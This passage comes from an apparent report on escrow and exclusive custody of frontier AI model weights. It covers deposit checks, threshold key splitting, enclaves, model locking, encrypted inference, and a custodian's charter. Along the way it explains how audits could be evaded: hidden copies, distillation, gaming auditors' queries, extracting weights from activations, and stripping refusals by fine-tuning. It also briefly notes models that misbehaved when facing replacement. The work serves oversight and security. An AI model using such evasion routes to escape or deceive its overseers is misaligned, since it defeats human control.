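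This method is poor at detecting small losses. If only 0.01 per cent of the data is missing, a check of 460 questions has about a 4.5 per cent chance of detecting it, and weekly checks would take a year to reach 91 per cent. To fix this, the owner can add redundant data before the deposit, so that small missing pieces can be rebuilt, and shuffle the blocks into a secret order, so that a dishonest holder can't concentrate the damage. Losses too small to detect reliably can then be repaired. Juels and Kaliski put the extra storage at around 15 per cent. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable settings, this approach cuts the chance of undetected, irreparable damage from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

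A holder can pass every check and still refuse to return the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge. Marlow would need a contract or a court to force its return.

### Matching the deposit to the deployed model

A file of zeros or last year's model would pass all these checks. To show that the deposit is the model Marlow's customers use, an auditor can run the deposited copy and compare its answers with those of the public service.

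For models with downloadable weights, people already check whether a service's answers match those from the released weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compared answers from 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven of the services gave a different distribution of answers. Across a range of alterations, the test's median power (the chance of catching a real difference) was 77.4 per cent with an average of ten samples per prompt.

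Outsiders can't check a closed model's developer in this way because they have nothing independent to compare the model with. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined resellers that claim to offer well-known closed models, using the official service as its standard. That can expose a reseller, but it can't show whether the official service has changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a related method, which also assumes the auditor has a faithful copy of the claimed model. A deposit would supply that copy for closed models.

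Comparing answers is less reliable than the Llama result suggests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same kind of test had power below 0.2 against quantised versions of smaller models, and usually close to 0.05, about what guessing would achieve at the usual significance level. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, because serving software varies, so an honest lab could fail the test. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to correct for this by calibrating its test on a range of legitimate settings. A pass is also weak evidence, since the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled.

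An auditor can do much better if the lab cooperates. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. A starting number called the seed determines the noise. If Marlow shares its seeds, an auditor with the deposited weights can add the same noise and see which token should have come out. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly, and that 300 tokens were enough to recognise a 4-bit version almost without error. A deposit agreement could require Marlow to share the seeds.

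Marlow might still recognise the auditor's questions and use the deposited model only for those. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that developers store records of real use, each with a hash that ties together the prompt, the model's output scores and the model itself. The developer would keep only records whose hash falls in an agreed range, which makes it hard to keep just the flattering ones. The paper estimates that this would add 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model. Some business customers, however, care whether a provider keeps their data, and AI companies offer them options to have none kept.

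Even complete logs would cover only the use that Marlow logs. If the chief executive runs a private copy on a spare cluster with logging switched off, there will be no logs of that use to compare.

A more direct check would use a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps data protected from the machine's own operator. It could compute the hash of the weights and inference code as the model runs, and an auditor could compare this with the deposit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this is one to four years away and questions whether existing AI chips are secure enough. The paper also suggests rerunning parts of the training and comparing the hash of the result. That would need bit-for-bit identical arithmetic, which is rare. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no randomness in its choice of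 words received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs. Special software can remove much of this variation if the hardware stays the same.

### Proof of retention or a second copy

A lab could keep its own weights and regularly publish a short proof that it still has them, since it can prove this without sending the file anywhere. The LessWrong proposal described earlier recommends such proofs over escrow because they create no new copy. It compares the resulting public record to a register of deeds. People would trust the record more as it grew longer. Labs could start by registering a fingerprint when they release a model and let auditors link it to the real model later.

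Proofs of this kind would strengthen the promise in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), which covers the models the company releases and those it deploys for significant internal use from 4 November 2025. Anthropic's reasons include research on past models, users who value a particular model, tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement and, more speculatively, the models' own welfare. It calls the commitment a small and low-cost first step. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

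Regular proofs would let outsiders check that Anthropic keeps its promise, but only escrow would keep the weights available if the company closed. Escrow adds a copy of the weights, which is less of a concern if the custodian's copy is encrypted and someone else has the key. But testing the deposit means decrypting and running it, so there is a second usable copy during the test. For a retired model that the developer is willing to keep, proofs seem the better choice. Escrow is worth the extra risk when there is reason to doubt that the developer will survive or keep its word.

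### Showing that no other copy exists

Backup escrow works however many copies Marlow keeps, but exclusive custody fails if Marlow keeps even one. Hashes and proofs of retrievability can't rule out a retained copy. They test whether someone can answer questions that require the file, and someone who has the file can decline to answer. Examining the deposit doesn't reveal whether other copies exist either, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

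The custodian can get round this for a single disk by filling it to capacity with random data and asking for all of it back. If the data comes back complete, the disk has no room left for the weights. Given enough time, the custodian could do this for every disk on Marlow's inventory, apart from those needed for other work. But a copy could be on a disk that isn't on the inventory, and a four-terabyte disk is small enough to hide in a coat pocket.

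The remaining evidence comes from people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff as highly feasible within a year. Both suit this problem because an engineer who set up an extra backup knows about it even if no test can find it. An agreement could also require sworn declarations and impose heavy penalties for any copy found later. These measures would probably deal with carelessness, but they would do much less against a chief executive who made a copy herself and told nobody.

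A rule that covered only files with the deposited hash would miss closely related models. A checkpoint from the day before training ended has a different hash but almost the same abilities. A few hours of fine-tuning after the deposit can change most of the weights slightly, which also changes the hash. Distillation means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The new model need not contain any of the original weights, and it can be much smaller, so it needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. Marlow could distil even a model under exclusive custody by collecting answers through the custodian's interface.

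Researchers can sometimes tell whether one model derives from another. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues that measures the correlation between the order of one model's training examples and the probability a second model assigns to them. A correlation suggests that the second model derives from the first. The test works with only part of the training order, and it still works if the second model was made by fine-tuning the first or merging it with others. This is a good reason to include the training order in the deposit, which adds little burden.

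Distillation may well defeat the test, since a distilled model learns from the original's answers and need not see the training examples in that order. The auditor also needs a suspect model to examine. An agreement would therefore have to cover any model that starts from the deposited weights or learns from their outputs. Each of these models would need its own deposit and checks, and Marlow's staff would have to report honestly that it exists.

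### Starting inside the training cluster

Most surplus copies are made before the final model exists. Training takes months on thousands of chips, some of which fail, so the software regularly saves checkpoints from which training can resume. By the end of training, Marlow's storage may hold several nearly finished models, backups of them, and copies that researchers made for experiments. A custodian who arrives then can take the final file but can only ask Marlow about the others.

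Custody is exclusive only if the custodian controls where the training software writes its checkpoints, from the time they become worth stealing, and logs every copy. Encrypting the weights during training would make this easier. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes a more radical approach, in which the participants train the model together and none of them ever has a complete set of weights to hide.

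*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a treaty arrangement that gives some sense of what containment would require. Weights would stay in the data centre where training took place, or in a few others. Those data centres would have to be registered and have very good security, probably with continuous monitoring of that security, and the other side might need to help run it. The paper rates the feasibility of this as medium, on a timescale of one to five years.

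A limit on outgoing data that is high enough to serve customers would only slow a leak of the weights. A service that produces a million tokens a second sends out roughly four megabytes of text a second. Someone who could smuggle weights out at that rate would need less than twelve days to take a four-terabyte model. The site would therefore also have to inspect what it sends out.

The paper also mentions a more speculative idea, in which a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer, runs only in a monitored data centre. Copies of the rest would be useless unless someone could rebuild the missing part. Martic and Leike's experiments with split models suggest that whether someone could do so depends heavily on which part is missing.

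A custodian can't introduce any of these measures for a model that a lab has already trained and copied freely. Exclusive custody of such a model would depend on declarations and penalties, so a custodian who wants stronger assurance has to accept a backup copy for now and prepare for the lab's next training run.

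## Splitting the keys and locking the weights to hardware

Key custody lets a custodian restrain Marlow without relying on the lab's promises. But one person holding the key could block the lab, sell the key or lose it. The usual solution is to divide the key among several people, and the standard method for doing so dates from 1979.

### Dividing a key

If a key is cut into pieces, each holder learns part of it, and losing one piece makes the rest useless. The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved both problems in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder can receive a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder alone can't work out the secret.

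Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, say 17, which gives the line

f(x) = 42 + 17x

All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The holders get f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93, and the dealer destroys the line.

If the first and third holders meet, they know that the line rises from 59 to 93 over two steps, so its slope is 34 ÷ 2 = 17. One step back from 59 is 59 − 17 = 42. Shamir's general method gets there in one calculation, multiplying each share by a number that depends only on which holders are present:

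59 × 3/(3 − 1) + 93 × 1/(1 − 3) = 42

Modulo 97, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. The two terms are 40 and 2, which again add up to 42.

The first holder alone knows only that f(1) = 59. A secret of 10 with a slope of 49 would give that share, and so would a secret of 90 with a slope of 66, since their sum, 156, leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. Each possible secret from 0 to 96 fits exactly one slope, so the holder has learned nothing about the secret. Without the modulus, a holder who knew the slope was positive could rule out every secret above 59.

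To require *k* holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with more random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Any *k* points determine this curve and therefore the secret *s*, while *k* − 1 points leave every secret equally likely. A real key might be 256 bits long, which needs a much larger prime than 97, but each share is still only about 32 bytes. Shares have to be as long as the secret to hide it completely, so a custodian would encrypt the terabytes of weights once and split the key instead of the weights.

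If the third holder brings 90 instead of 93, the calculation gives 92, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone who was wrong. The dealer can prevent this by publishing information that lets everyone check each share. The dealer also knows the key, so Marlow shouldn't be the dealer. Instead, each holder can choose a random secret, split it among all the holders, and add up the shares they receive. Each total is then a share of a key that no single person has ever seen.

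When a holder leaves, the others can replace the line without changing the secret. With a slope of 30, the shares become 72, 5 and 35, and an old share no longer works with a new one. But anyone with two old shares can still recover 42. If enough old shares may have leaked, the custodian has to encrypt the weights with a new key, which protects them only if nobody kept the old encrypted file.

### How many holders must agree

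A threshold scheme has *n* holders, any *k* of whom can rebuild the key, so *k* conspirators are enough to obtain it. If *n* − *k* + 1 holders refuse to cooperate or lose their shares, nobody can rebuild it. The last column of the table shows the chance of being locked out on a given day if each holder is unreachable one day in ten, independently of the others.

| Scheme | Holders needed to misuse the key | Holders needed to block it | Chance of a lockout |
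|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.8% |

Requiring every key holder to agree would be a bad rule for a lab that needs its model every day. Adding holders helps with both the risk of collusion and the risk that too few holders are available. A rule requiring six of nine holders (nine is the number of founders in Forethought's plan) would take twice as many conspirators to defeat as a three-of-five rule and be about equally reliable.

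These figures assume that the holders are independent, and real ones may not be. Three officials of the same ministry fall ill separately, but they obey the same minister. A war or a strike could also make several holders unreachable at once. The number of institutions therefore matters more than the number of people. The dealer can split the key between institutions first, then split each institution's share among its staff.

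If too many key shares are permanently lost, Marlow loses the weights and everything it spent on training them. This risk favors a lower *k*, while the risk that holders will conspire favors a higher one. Keeping a spare copy of the key in a vault would protect against lost shares without lowering *k*, but anyone who could open the vault could decrypt the weights without the other holders.

The best-documented working example is the protection of the master key for the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. Digital signatures let computers detect forged entries in this system, and all the signatures ultimately depend on the master key for its top level, the root zone. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key at two sites, in Virginia and California. The copies are stored in hardware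 security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that can use a key without revealing it.

Four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites in which the module signs the working keys for the coming months. Under ICANN's published practice statement, each site has seven "crypto officers" from the internet community outside ICANN, and at least three must take part to activate the module. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backup, and restoring the backup would require five of them. ICANN films the ceremonies and publishes the scripts and recordings.

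Each officer holds a physical key to a safe-deposit box inside the site, not the master key itself. The box contains a smart card that helps to activate the module. ICANN's staff control the building and the safes, so an officer can't reach the card without them. The staff aren't supposed to activate the module without the officers, but they could drill open the boxes.

Even this arrangement has had trouble with access. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling, so several of them sent in their safe-deposit keys and followed by video while ICANN staff signed enough material for nine months. ICANN never needed the backup quorum, but it did set aside the rule that outsiders must be in the room.

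The ceremonies work because signatures can be made months ahead, but a lab's servers restart often and need the weights each time. The master key also never leaves its module, whereas in ordinary use a model's weights are in the memory of thousands of chips.

### Keeping the weights secret while they run

Splitting the key protects the weights only until the chips decrypt them for use. If the key-holders meet on Monday and someone at Marlow then copies the decrypted weights from memory, refusing to meet the next Monday won't stop that copy from being used.

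Labs normally deal with this by limiting who may use the machines. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that building a model takes many teams, so many people get access to its weights. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team watch for unusual behaviour. These measures help protect against thieves and careless employees, but the team works for the lab, so a chief executive can overrule or replace it.

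Trusted execution environments, also called enclaves, don't depend on the lab's staff, because the processor encrypts whatever leaves its protected area of memory. Remote attestation lets the custodian check what is running in the enclave before it releases the key:

1. The custodian examines the inference software and records its hash.
2. Marlow starts the software in an enclave, and the hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded.
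3. The chip signs this hash together with a random number that the custodian has just sent, which stops Marlow from reusing an old statement. It signs with a private key that the manufacturer put into the chip.
4. The custodian checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with its own.
5. If they match, each key-holder sends its share in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.

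The enclave then rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights, so no person sees either. Restarting the machine clears its memory, so the procedure has to be repeated. Software can do all of this automatically, but the key-holders' approval then becomes a standing rule instead of a decision made at each restart.

The hash shows which program is running, but someone still has to judge whether that program is safe. If the approved software can save the weights to disk or fine-tune them on any data, the enclave will allow it. The custodian therefore has to understand the code and review every update. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for narrow output channels and for the same protection during fine-tuning, because an enclave used only for answering requests would leave the weights exposed at other stages.

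Enclaves slow computation only slightly when the AI chip itself has a protected mode. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which the overhead was below 7 per cent. The overhead is much higher when only the ordinary processor has an enclave. *SecureInfer* (2025) tested a compromise that keeps the most sensitive parts of the computation in the processor's enclave and sends the rest to an unprotected graphics chip. This was 4.7 times faster than running everything in the enclave, but still took about twice as long as using the graphics chip alone.

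In 2026, enclaves are closer to deployment than any other available protection for weights in use. Chip makers and large cloud companies already sell them. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on enclave systems for serving models, but it describes the gap between demonstrations and production as substantial. There is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers. A custodian who relies on a manufacturer's signatures also has to trust the manufacturer, since anyone with its signing keys could vouch for an enclave that doesn't exist.

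Independent researchers have repeatedly extracted protected data from enclaves on leading manufacturers' processors, most often when they had physical control of the machine. This risk is manageable for most customers, because the cloud company that owns the machine has little reason to attack them, but it is the central problem for a custodian, since Marlow owns the machines and may be the party the enclave is supposed to restrain. *AI Security Priorities* says these protections were not designed for sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. A custodian could put the machines in a building that Marlow doesn't control, or seal and watch them where they are, and use enclaves as a second barrier.

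### Chips that encrypt what they train

An enclave for inference doesn't protect weights that leaked before the deposit. Model locking, which the custody plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues uses, would start protecting the weights earlier. A secure processor next to each AI chip controls everything that goes in and out of the chip, and encrypts any weights that leave it. Each checkpoint is therefore encrypted from the moment it is saved, so engineers have no readable copies that they could accidentally leave on other disks.

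Thousands of chips have to exchange data during training, so each must be able to read what the others send. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design, flexHEG, that could allow this. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", which encrypts data so that only the intended recipient can read it. The recipient might be the guarantee processor in another enclosure, the chip's owner or a regulator. Marlow's network would carry only encrypted data between the chips.

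The custodian could also tie a finished model to particular machines. Each hardened chip would have a private key that never leaves it and a matching public key that anyone can use to encrypt data for it. If the custodian encrypts the weights for a hundred approved chips, only those chips can run the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors would then know exactly where the model can run, but warns that without substantial hardening, an attacker with physical access could extract a chip's private key and decrypt the weights elsewhere.

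Locking leaves the lab free to test the model and therefore, as Al Ramiah and colleagues concede, to misuse it. The chips could limit the tests by running only software the custodian has approved. That would combine locking with attestation and involve the custodian much more in the lab's daily work.

A lock is only useful if nobody can train a similar model without it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments restrict large or risky training runs to chips with the lock, and that auditors visit the sites to check. The existing stock of unlocked chips makes this difficult, and it will keep growing until locked chips are available. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that model locking needs between one and five years of research. Writing in September 2025, they expected FlexHEG devices, which were not yet available, to take several years.

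*LLA* (2025) proposes a simpler lock, an AI chip with a small secret key built into its circuits. The owner alters selected parameters of the trained model to match the key, without retraining it. A chip with the wrong key would then give much worse answers. Such a lock could make a stolen copy of the altered weights nearly worthless, but it would do little against the lab itself, which could have kept the unaltered weights.

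*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two ways to tie a model to physical objects. The first makes the model depend on a chip's fingerprint, which comes from tiny accidental differences in manufacturing, to run correctly. The second builds the weights into the silicon, so that the model and the chip become inseparable. A custodian could then count and guard copies of the model almost as it would weapons, though someone would still have to guard the design files. Every new version would need new chips, which doesn't suit labs that update their models every few months.

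### Giving each party part of the model

Martic and colleagues turned to model splitting at DeepMind in 2018 because other techniques for sharing control were far too slow for large neural networks. In their example, Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest. Alice computes the first layer's output and sends it to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob works out how the output should change and sends the correction for the first layer back to Alice. Neither can run or train the model alone, and the process is almost as fast as ordinary computing.

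The security depends on how hard it would be for Bob to replace the missing layer. They measured this by training a network fully, resetting one layer to random values, and retraining until the network was as good as before:

hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ cost of reaching it originally

A hardness of 1 would mean that Bob's layers save him no training. For two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, recovering full performance took about 40 per cent as much training as the original. Recovering somewhat lower performance often took much less. The game-playing agents were harder to restore, partly because they could not generate useful experience without the missing layer. Recovery was much easier when one type of agent could reuse the stored experience of the fully trained version.

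For a model that cost $100 million to train, 40 per cent is $40 million, which would deter many thieves but not a government. Marlow is in a better position than an outside thief because it already has the training data, the chips and the people who trained the model. And 40 per cent is an upper limit on the difficulty, as Martic and colleagues stress, since they tried only a few retraining methods and faster ones probably exist.

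There is reason to expect a lower figure for language models. ResNet50 was easier than AlexNet to restore to a middling level of performance, and Martic and colleagues attribute this to its residual connections, which carry information past a layer. Language models use such connections throughout. A dishonest partner may also have recorded the missing layer's inputs and outputs during normal use, which the 2018 experiments did not test. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) report that researchers have since reconstructed users' inputs from the data exchanged between the parts of split models, and have recovered weights from a related scheme that shuffled them.

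Splitting therefore seems useful for limiting daily use, because Bob has to ask Alice for every answer. It is a weak guarantee that Bob can never get the full model, and it is still a research idea for frontier models.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Unlike splitting, cryptography can in principle let machines run a model that none of their owners can read. In secure multi-party computation, several parties hold random-looking shares and calculate with them. Suppose a weight is 42 and two parties hold 60 and 79, which add up to 139, or 42 modulo 97. To multiply the weight by 3 without learning it, each party multiplies its own share by 3 modulo 97, giving 83 and 43. These add up to 126, or 29 modulo 97, the same result as 3 × 42.

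That example is easy because the 3 is public. When both numbers are secret, the parties need extra random numbers prepared in advance and have to exchange messages. The steps in a language model other than multiplication and addition, such as turning scores into probabilities, take many rounds of messages, which account for most of the running time.

Homomorphic encryption lets one machine calculate on encrypted numbers without exchanging messages with other machines. A widely used scheme called CKKS packs many numbers into a single ciphertext, an encrypted block of data. The machine can add and multiply these blocks, and whoever has the key decrypts the result. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explains that this is slow because each ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications before the machine has to refresh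 it, which takes a long time. Refreshing also adds a small error.

These methods look ideal for custody. Marlow could run an encrypted model on its own computers while a group of key-holders controlled the decryption of every answer. Nobody would have to trust a chip maker, and the weights would never exist in readable form after encryption. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check and secure commercial AI services, finds that these methods offer the strongest guarantees of any it covers.

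They are also extremely slow. *From Models to Services* reports that PUMA, the first multi-party system tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, needed about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take more than forty hours. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports that BumbleBee, a two-party system, took about eight minutes per token on a model of the same size. These models are tiny by the standards of 2026, when the largest have more than a trillion parameters.

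Das and colleagues examined 62 such systems published since 2022. The largest model any of these systems had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024 that still stood in July 2026. Das and colleagues project that a model with about 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours for each token and terabytes of communication to set up. They also cite a review that finds homomorphic encryption roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing for language models.

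The published figures can't establish which system is best. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair tested under matching conditions. Some figures leave out the preparation stage, and others come from a simplified model or a very fast network. No paper's headline speed-up came from better cryptography alone. The slowdowns above are therefore good evidence of how large the problem is, but they don't reliably show how fast it is shrinking.

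Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and merely tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. Only four are built to withstand a party that cheats, as a chief executive planning a coup would, and this protection slows the computation further. Encrypted computation may be practical for small models or occasional tests, but a lab can't run its daily work on it.

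### A vault that does the computing

If encrypted computing is too slow and enclaves are too weak, the remaining possibility is better hardware. *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda from July 2026, proposes a secure weight module (SWM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a model's weights and does all computing with them internally. It resembles the modules that hold the internet's master key, but those need only a simple chip for signing, while an SWM would need something close to a complete AI accelerator.

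An enclave shares its processor with an operating system, drivers and other software, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The SWM would have none of these, and would only accept requests and return answers, with no command for reading the weights. One part of its memory would hold the weights, which the device could write only once, and another would hold the inputs and outputs. Fixed circuits between the two would keep weight data from leaking across, and a separate monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations. Because the device would do so little, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

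This would suit exclusive custody fairly well. Marlow's chief executive could not copy a model in an SWM, and write-once memory would stop her from fine-tuning it to remove its refusals. But the lab's researchers couldn't fine-tune it or study its internal workings either. For that they would need another copy outside the module, with its own protection. The weights also exist outside the module before anyone loads them, so the SWM protects only the finished model, and the training cluster needs other safeguards.

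It also does not stop a rival from distilling the model from its answers. The agenda suggests returning less information with each answer, adding noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. It describes the problem as open, noting that hardware security modules took decades of cryptographic research to make safe in this respect and that AI has no equivalent yet.

The agenda aims for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. It describes the complete module as "several years away" from production and quotes estimates of eighteen months to four years for the tamper resistance alone, if the device has to withstand a well-resourced state. The experts who ranked its priorities placed the SWM eighth in importance and enclaves fourth, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective projects.

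Someone would still have to hold the keys that prove an SWM is genuine and that load the weights into it. For today's enclaves, the hardware manufacturer usually holds these keys. The agenda suggests that SWMs may need a different arrangement and says that the question has to be settled early. A threshold scheme is an obvious candidate, in which case the custodian would still have to choose *k* and *n*, even with the best hardware.

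### The Clipper chip

The United States once tried to sell hardware whose keys were held by third parties. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government wanted Americans to have strong encryption, but also wanted police to be able to listen to calls when they had legal authority.

Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The government split this key into two components and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a division of the Treasury. One component alone revealed nothing about the key, so this was a threshold scheme that required both holders. With each call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. An investigator with a warrant would obtain both components, rebuild the chip's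 key and use it to decrypt the call.

Critics objected to the design almost at once. The encryption algorithm was secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly. Both key-holders belonged to the executive branch, as did the agencies that wanted to listen. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap, and American customers could get unescrowed encryption elsewhere. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that a user could keep the chip's encryption while blocking investigators' access.

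The government made the system a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, but few people outside the government bought it. Officials turned to other schemes for government access to keys, and by 1996 Clipper was effectively dead. Blaze's finding hurt it, though a flaw in a chip can be repaired. The larger problem was that the escrow gave buyers no benefit and they were free to choose something else.

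Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a government could require a lock at the factory, which was never realistic for telephone encryption. Clipper's key-holders existed to let the government listen in secret, but a custodian who can only refuse to unlock a model could not help it do that.

The objection to Clipper's key-holders also applies to weight escrow, because two agencies that answer to the same president provide only one safeguard, however the key is divided. Clipper's secrecy is easier to avoid. Its designers published neither the algorithm nor the chip design and asked the public to trust them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would publish the designs of the secure processor and its enclosure, so that every party to an agreement could inspect them before relying on them.

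## Using a model that someone else holds

Under exclusive custody, every use of a model goes through the custodian, including the frontier lab's own daily work. Whether that would be workable for the lab depends on procedures, such as what its staff may do without asking and what happens when the custodian doesn't answer a request. No frontier lab is known to have worked this way, but cloud companies, government laboratories and government testers already hold or use models that other firms built.

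### A working week

Suppose Marlow has given up its only usable copy of the model, and the custodian runs the model in its own building. Marlow's staff send their work there through an interface.

Serving customers is the easiest job to move. Marlow needs only the model's answers, so the custodian can give one standing permission for an approved version of the model and the software that runs it, and check the hashes of both whenever a machine restarts. Engineers change the software often to fix faults or cut costs, and the custodian has to review each change, which causes delays. If a review takes three days, a bug like the one that put Thai characters into Anthropic's English answers lasts three days longer.

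The other difficulty is keeping customers' data private. A law firm that trusts Marlow with its documents may not want a government department to see them. The custodian could use enclaves that hide the requests even from itself, but then it couldn't detect someone using the model to plan a campaign against a minister.

Researchers need more freedom than customers do. They routinely try new instructions and tools, compare versions, and test what the model does without its safeguards, and they write much of the code on the day they run it. A custodian that read every script would halt research, so it would instead have to approve the environment where scripts run. That environment would have no internet connection and would limit how much data each person can take out. The limit can be strict because most experiments end in a few tables and charts. At 100 megabytes a day, one researcher would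 need about 110 years to copy out a four-terabyte model, and 200 researchers working together would need 200 days.

Small outputs can still reveal part of the model. Many experiments use the scores that the model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used such scores to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, or a mathematical equivalent, for less than $20. The custodian could make this harder by rounding the scores or adding noise, but that would spoil some experiments.

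Inspecting the model's internal workings is much harder to arrange. Researchers record activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, and sometimes change them to see how the answer changes. This work might uncover a secret loyalty, so the custodian also has reason to want it done, but it produces a very large amount of data. In a model with 100 layers that each pass on 8,192 two-byte numbers, each token produces about 1.6 megabytes of activations, compared with roughly four bytes of text. The activations for two and a half million tokens take up about as much space as a four-terabyte model.

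Activations can also reveal the weights. Much of a layer's work is multiplying its input by a table of weights, and anyone with enough pairs of inputs and outputs can solve for the table. If the table takes in 8,192 numbers, 8,192 sufficiently different tokens, or about 6,000 words of text, are enough in principle, though rounding errors raise the number somewhat. The activations therefore have to stay in the building, where Marlow's researchers have to analyse them on the custodian's computers and leave with only their results.

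Fine-tuning creates a new set of weights, which the custodian has to store under the same protection as the old one. The custodian can record who ordered the job and keep the data and code, but it has a harder time judging whether the job is harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though by less. The custodian therefore cannot safely judge a job by its size or by how harmless its data looks.

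The custodian could instead test the finished model by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests before anyone may use it. This would probably reveal that a chief executive had removed the model's refusals, but it could easily miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. The staffing for job reviews is manageable. If Marlow ran 200 jobs a week and each took half an hour to review, the custodian would need two or three full-time reviewers, plus others to cover nights and weekends.

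Marlow needs the old model to write training examples and grade answers for its successor, but it doesn't need the old weight file, because training starts from random weights. If the custodian wants every checkpoint of the successor, it also has to control the training cluster. Delays are most expensive during training. A cluster of 100,000 chips, at an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, costs $200,000 an hour whether or not it is working. Chip failures interrupt long runs, sometimes in the middle of the night. If a restart had to wait two hours for a signature, the wait would cost $400,000.

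Restarts with unchanged code therefore need automatic permission, so that the reviewers can look at changes to the code and the data. Someone planting a loyalty in the model would do it through such changes, and a long training run has far more of them than a small staff could read closely.

### What the charter has to settle

Most of this work can go ahead only under standing permissions, so the custodian's charter (its founding rules) matters more than any single decision its staff make. The table gives one possible set of rules, with illustrative times.

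| Request | Who asks | Who approves | Time to answer | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve an approved version | Operations staff | The custodian, every three months | Two weeks | Service continues for another month |
| Run an experiment on the sealed machines | Any registered researcher | Software, within published limits | Minutes | The job waits |
| Fine-tune the model | A researcher and the safety officer | The custodian's duty reviewer | Four hours, day or night | Refused |
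| Change the approved software or training code | Two engineers | Two of the custodian's reviewers | Two working days | Refused, with a right of appeal |
| Take weights out of the building | Marlow's board | The key-holders, by their threshold | Thirty days | Refused |
| Stop the model, or return to an earlier approved version | Marlow or the custodian, alone | Nobody | None | Goes ahead |

Requiring two signatures achieves little if one signatory can dismiss the other. Marlow's chief executive and an engineer who reports to her would in effect be one signatory. The safety officer in the table would have to be someone she can't remove on her own, perhaps because the board appoints the officer.

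Permissions should expire so that approval for one experiment doesn't become permanent. But expiry also lets the custodian close Marlow's service by failing to renew its permission, so the extra month in the first row gives Marlow time to appeal. The custodian's power to stop the model needs a similar limit. A shutdown order could lapse after three days unless an independent panel confirms it, so that the custodian can't keep the service offline to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

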